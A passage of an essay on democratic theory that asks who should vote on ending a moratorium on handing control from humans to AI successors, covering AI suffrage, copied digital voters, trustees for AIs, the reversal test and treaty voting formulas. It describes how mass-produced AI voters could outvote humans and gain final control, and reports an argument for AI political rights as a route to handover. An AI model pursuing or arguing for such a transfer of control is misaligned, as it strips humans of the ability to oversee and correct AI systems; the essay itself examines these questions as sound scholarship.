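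Goodin's wider version would include every AI that might exist. In a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius works out what that could mean for future people. He imagines that each possible person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever would be best for that person, with a weight proportional to what the person stands to gain or lose.

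The outcome then depends on a disputed question in metaphysics, whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it can, the weighted votes add up to total welfare, as under totalism. Eight billion humans who each lost 10 units from succession would have a combined weight of 80 billion. A trillion digital minds who each gained a tenth of a unit by existing would have 100 billion, so they would win despite being barely happy. If existing can't be better than never existing, beings who would exist under only one of the outcomes have nothing at stake, so their angels abstain and those who will exist either way decide alone. Arrhenius offers this as ideal theory, not as a practical voting system.

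The principle also assumes that voters have interests before the decision is made. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that designers could give a digital mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Designers could just as easily give it a strong wish for AI rule or for human rule. If such wishes counted, whoever built the most minds could decide the vote.

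### Votes for AIs

AIs that already exist when the vote takes place are a simpler case, because their existence doesn't depend on the result. Bentham's Bulldog considers political rights for digital minds one of the more promising routes to a handover, since digital minds would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. The essay answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the only way to prevent a handover in a world full of digital minds is to disenfranchise the digital minds. It also suggests that voting may matter only because of the decisions it produces, and notes that few people object to denying children the vote.

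Giving digital minds a vote is a problem because people can copy software. Suppose 8 billion humans all vote to keep the ban, a million digital voters all want to end it, and the number of digital voters doubles every month. The digital voters would have a majority after 13 months.

| Share needed to lift the ban | Digital voters needed | Months until there are enough |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Just over 8 billion | 13 |
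| Two thirds | 16 billion | 14 |
| 90 per cent | 72 billion | 17 |
| 99 per cent | 792 billion | 20 |

Raising the threshold from a bare majority to 99 per cent would delay the end of the ban by seven months. Only a unanimity rule would stop the digital voters from ending it, but that rule would also let any one person keep the ban forever. A government that wanted permanent human rule could likewise mass-produce voters who would never agree to end the ban.

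Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce reliable supporters of any cause, societies must "modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". In their earlier paper, they judge whether such rules are fair by asking what humans would accept for themselves. They expect that societies would limit reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. If people could duplicate themselves, each original might have to share one vote with all of their copies.

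Sharing one vote could work for exact copies, but a company could avoid the rule by training a million slightly different minds. Somebody would then have to decide how different two minds must be to count as two voters. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the propositions as "Too conservative, too anthropomorphic", because they adapt ideas about human rights to a world where the concepts behind those ideas may not survive. "One mind, one vote" may be one of those ideas, since it requires minds that officials can count.

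Drafters could avoid counting individual AIs by giving all AI voters together a fixed share, such as 10 votes in 100. Copying an AI would then not increase the AIs' total. If lifting the ban took 67 votes, it would need 57 of the 90 human votes (63 per cent) with every AI vote in favour, or 67 (74 per cent) with every AI vote against. But there is no principled reason to choose 10 votes rather than 1 or 40, and with 67 votes the AIs could lift the ban without any human support.

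If AIs could outvote humans on any question, they would already have final control. Creating such an electorate would therefore be a handover, which a moratorium on succession would have to forbid. Humans therefore have to make at least the first decision, because giving AIs a decisive share of the votes from the start would transfer control before the vote on whether to allow it.

### A voice without a vote

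AIs' interests could still have some influence. As Arrhenius notes, a say in a decision can be a vote, a veto, or only a right to join the discussion or make proposals. A moratorium could create a small chamber of human trustees who speak for AIs. They could publish evidence on how AIs are treated, question the official reviewers, and force an early review of the ban, but they couldn't end it. This would make it harder for legislators to ignore evidence that the successors would be good, and would add little to the risk of a hasty succession. A limit, such as one forced review every three years, would stop the trustees from pressuring the legislature with constant reviews.

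There is some evidence that people can represent others honestly. *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* cites research from Kochi University in Japan in which parents were asked to vote on behalf of their children. In a sizable minority of cases, they chose a different party from their usual one. Trustees for AIs would have a harder job, because parents know their children well, while what is good for an AI may be very different from what is good for a human. An AI could tell its trustee what it wanted, but its makers might have chosen that answer.

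The trustees would need instructions about AIs that don't exist yet. They could be told to speak for existing digital minds and to object to any plan likely to create miserable ones. This would suit moral views Shulman and Bostrom describe, on which people have strong reason to avoid creating bad lives but no duty to create good ones. Trustees with these instructions would never argue for ending the ban so that more happy AIs could exist. They might even oppose a handover if the proposed successors seemed likely to mistreat other AIs.

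However, opponents of women's suffrage used to argue that women did not need the vote because their husbands and fathers already represented them. If AIs turned out to be conscious and capable of judging political questions, trustees could become a similar excuse for denying them a vote. The arrangement is easier to defend if it is temporary, with a date for deciding whether AIs should speak for themselves.

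### Keeping the decision human

Some people would give AIs no vote because nobody has shown that they have interests that matter. In another chapter of Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that a member of an electorate must be affected by its decisions, be conscious or able to feel, and be an agent, for example by being able to comply with the law. Without some test beyond being affected, the all-affected principle would include far too much, because both goal-directed software and viruses have interests in a thin sense. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are uncertain whether AIs will ever qualify.

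Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present AIs are conscious to any degree. If they aren't, giving one a vote would in effect give its maker an extra vote. That is a good reason to exclude AIs for now, but we may later learn whether they are conscious, so a rule that excludes them for this reason should have a review clause. The American laws against AI personhood lack one.

Others would let only humans vote, whatever people learn about AIs, because humans are the ones who would lose control. Being deeply affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a vote on it. Someone who needs a kidney, for example, gets no vote on whether a stranger donates one. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related objection that people who use the principle to argue for global democracy don't explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected.

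Political power is different from a kidney because it is power over others. In March 1992, South Africa held a referendum on whether to continue negotiating an end to apartheid. Only white people could vote, and about 69 per cent voted to continue. If most had voted no, hardly anyone today would think that black South Africans should have accepted the result. But black South Africans already lived under that government, whereas many of the possible successors would never exist if the ban stayed. The comparison is more troubling if conscious AIs already live under human law. They would have a strong claim to protection, and perhaps to some share in government. A share is much less than final control over everyone else, though it could become that if there were enough of them.

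Shulman and Bostrom consider the argument that communities may favour their own members, as states favour their citizens over needier foreigners. They point out that someone's AI assistant may be closer to that person's community than a human stranger on the other side of the world. They also ask whether privileging humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Part of their answer is that digital minds may differ from humans in ways that justify different treatment, but this justification wouldn't apply to a faithful digital copy of a human brain.

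An all-human electorate could still consider AIs' interests. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99 per cent of all resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. The digital minds would lose almost nothing compared with having everything. Most humans might find the result at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Voters could reasonably approve such a bargain if they trusted the AIs to keep it, but they would have to make that judgment before the handover.

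### Is the preference for human rule a bias?

If only humans vote, the voters will be deciding whether to give up something they already have, and people often overvalue what they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group of customers already had a very reliable supply, and another had a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their service and only 5.7 per cent chose the second group's. In the second group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's.

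Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias that works on anything that comes in degrees. If people think that both more and less of something would be bad, they should explain why the present amount is best. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people who object to raising it with a safe technology would also object to lowering it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were ideal.

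For succession, the quantity could be the share of important decisions that AIs make with no human able to overrule them. Many people who would hate to see that share rise would be glad to see it fall, so they pass the test. If the share is zero, it can't fall, so zero can be best if raising it would make things worse, whereas a share in the middle of the range is best only if lowering it would make things worse too. The simple test therefore does little to discredit a preference for human rule.

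Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger version, the double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that people take a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone becomes more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been a good idea even without the poison.

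A version for government might begin with a disease that weakens human judgement. People let trusted AIs make some final decisions, which keeps government about as good as it was. If people would leave the AIs in place after the disease passes, they seem to have a reason to want AIs in that role now, without any disease.

One reply is that the people in the story, unlike people today, have learned from watching the AIs govern for years. They can also remove the AIs if they change their minds, which would be impossible after succession. So at most the story supports limited, reversible trials.

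Another reply is that lifting the ban is risky, though Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone doesn't favour leaving things as they are. It does so only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. The losses are larger in the first section's example, where bad successors bring a loss of 1,000. This justifies keeping the ban until people know more, but not keeping it forever if the risk falls.

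Two further replies would hold however good the news about AI was. Some people think morality is about benefiting those who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, the happiness of successors who would exist only because of a handover is no reason for one. Others value human descent for its own sake. The reversal test applies only to judgements about which consequences are better overall, so it can't show that either group is mistaken. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and succession would be one of the largest.

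The test is more useful for small steps. If a city council opposes both increasing and decreasing the share of its port's traffic that an AI schedules, the council should be able to explain why the current share is right.

### Counting states or counting people

Even if only humans vote, drafters have to decide whether to count governments or people. In a treaty, each member normally has one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. The following example uses round numbers that roughly match real ones.

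| Members | Average population | Total population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 large states | 470 million | 4.7 billion |
| 50 medium states | 50 million | 2.5 billion |
| 130 small states | About 6 million | 0.8 billion |

Two thirds of the 190 states is 127. If votes are counted by state, the small states could lift the ban even if all the others voted to keep it, because they make up 68 per cent of the states, though they contain only 10 per cent of the people. The ten large states and 26 of the medium ones contain 6 billion people, or 75 per cent, but make up only 19 per cent of the states, so they could lift the ban on their own only if votes were counted by population.

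Succession would take control from individuals as well as governments, which is a strong argument for counting people rather than countries. But a world referendum would be hard to run, and in many countries the government could dictate the result. If governments instead cast votes in proportion to population, a dictator ruling a billion people would cast a billion votes without consulting them. Voting by population would also let India and China together block any two-thirds majority, since they have a little over a third of the world's people.

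Requiring two thirds of both states and people would prevent either group from ending the ban alone. It would also make a permanent human-favouring default more likely. In the example, 64 small states with about 5 per cent of the world's people could keep the ban. Some might do so on principle and others to hold out for money.

The Council of the European Union has a partial solution to a similar problem. Most of its laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states, containing 65 per cent of the population, but at least four states must join to block one on grounds of population, so three large countries can't do it alone. A moratorium could protect large populations from small ones by requiring any blocking group of states to contain at least 15 per cent of the world's people. In the example, even all 130 small states would then need some medium or large allies. None of these formulas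 would stop a powerful state that lost the vote from leaving the treaty.

### People not yet born

People born after the vote would live with the result the longest, but they can't vote in it. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, Tännsjö denies that present decisions can affect people who live several generations from now. A common argument for such views is that large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. If the ban ended, most people born a century later would not have existed had it stayed, and the reverse is also true, so neither group could complain that the other decision would have left them better off.

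Anyone who accepts this argument for leaving out distant future humans should also leave out AIs that would exist only after a handover. Someone who rejects it and thinks unborn humans should count could still ignore unborn AIs because they aren't descended from humans, but not merely because they don't exist yet.

Drafters could try to represent the future by giving young people's votes more weight. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a more general rule under which a vote's weight depends on how much the decision affects the voter. That rule would be hard to apply here, because a 20-year-old has more years to lose from a bad handover, but a dying person who hopes that AI will find a cure may care more about the result. Axel Gosseries, in Bowman's collection, finds the main arguments for giving older people's votes less weight initially plausible, but thinks they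 face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.

Requiring two votes, spaced years apart, would be simpler. If they were 20 years apart, people born just after the first could vote in the second. Twenty years may be too long to delay a justified handover, but even a five-year gap would let many new adults vote.
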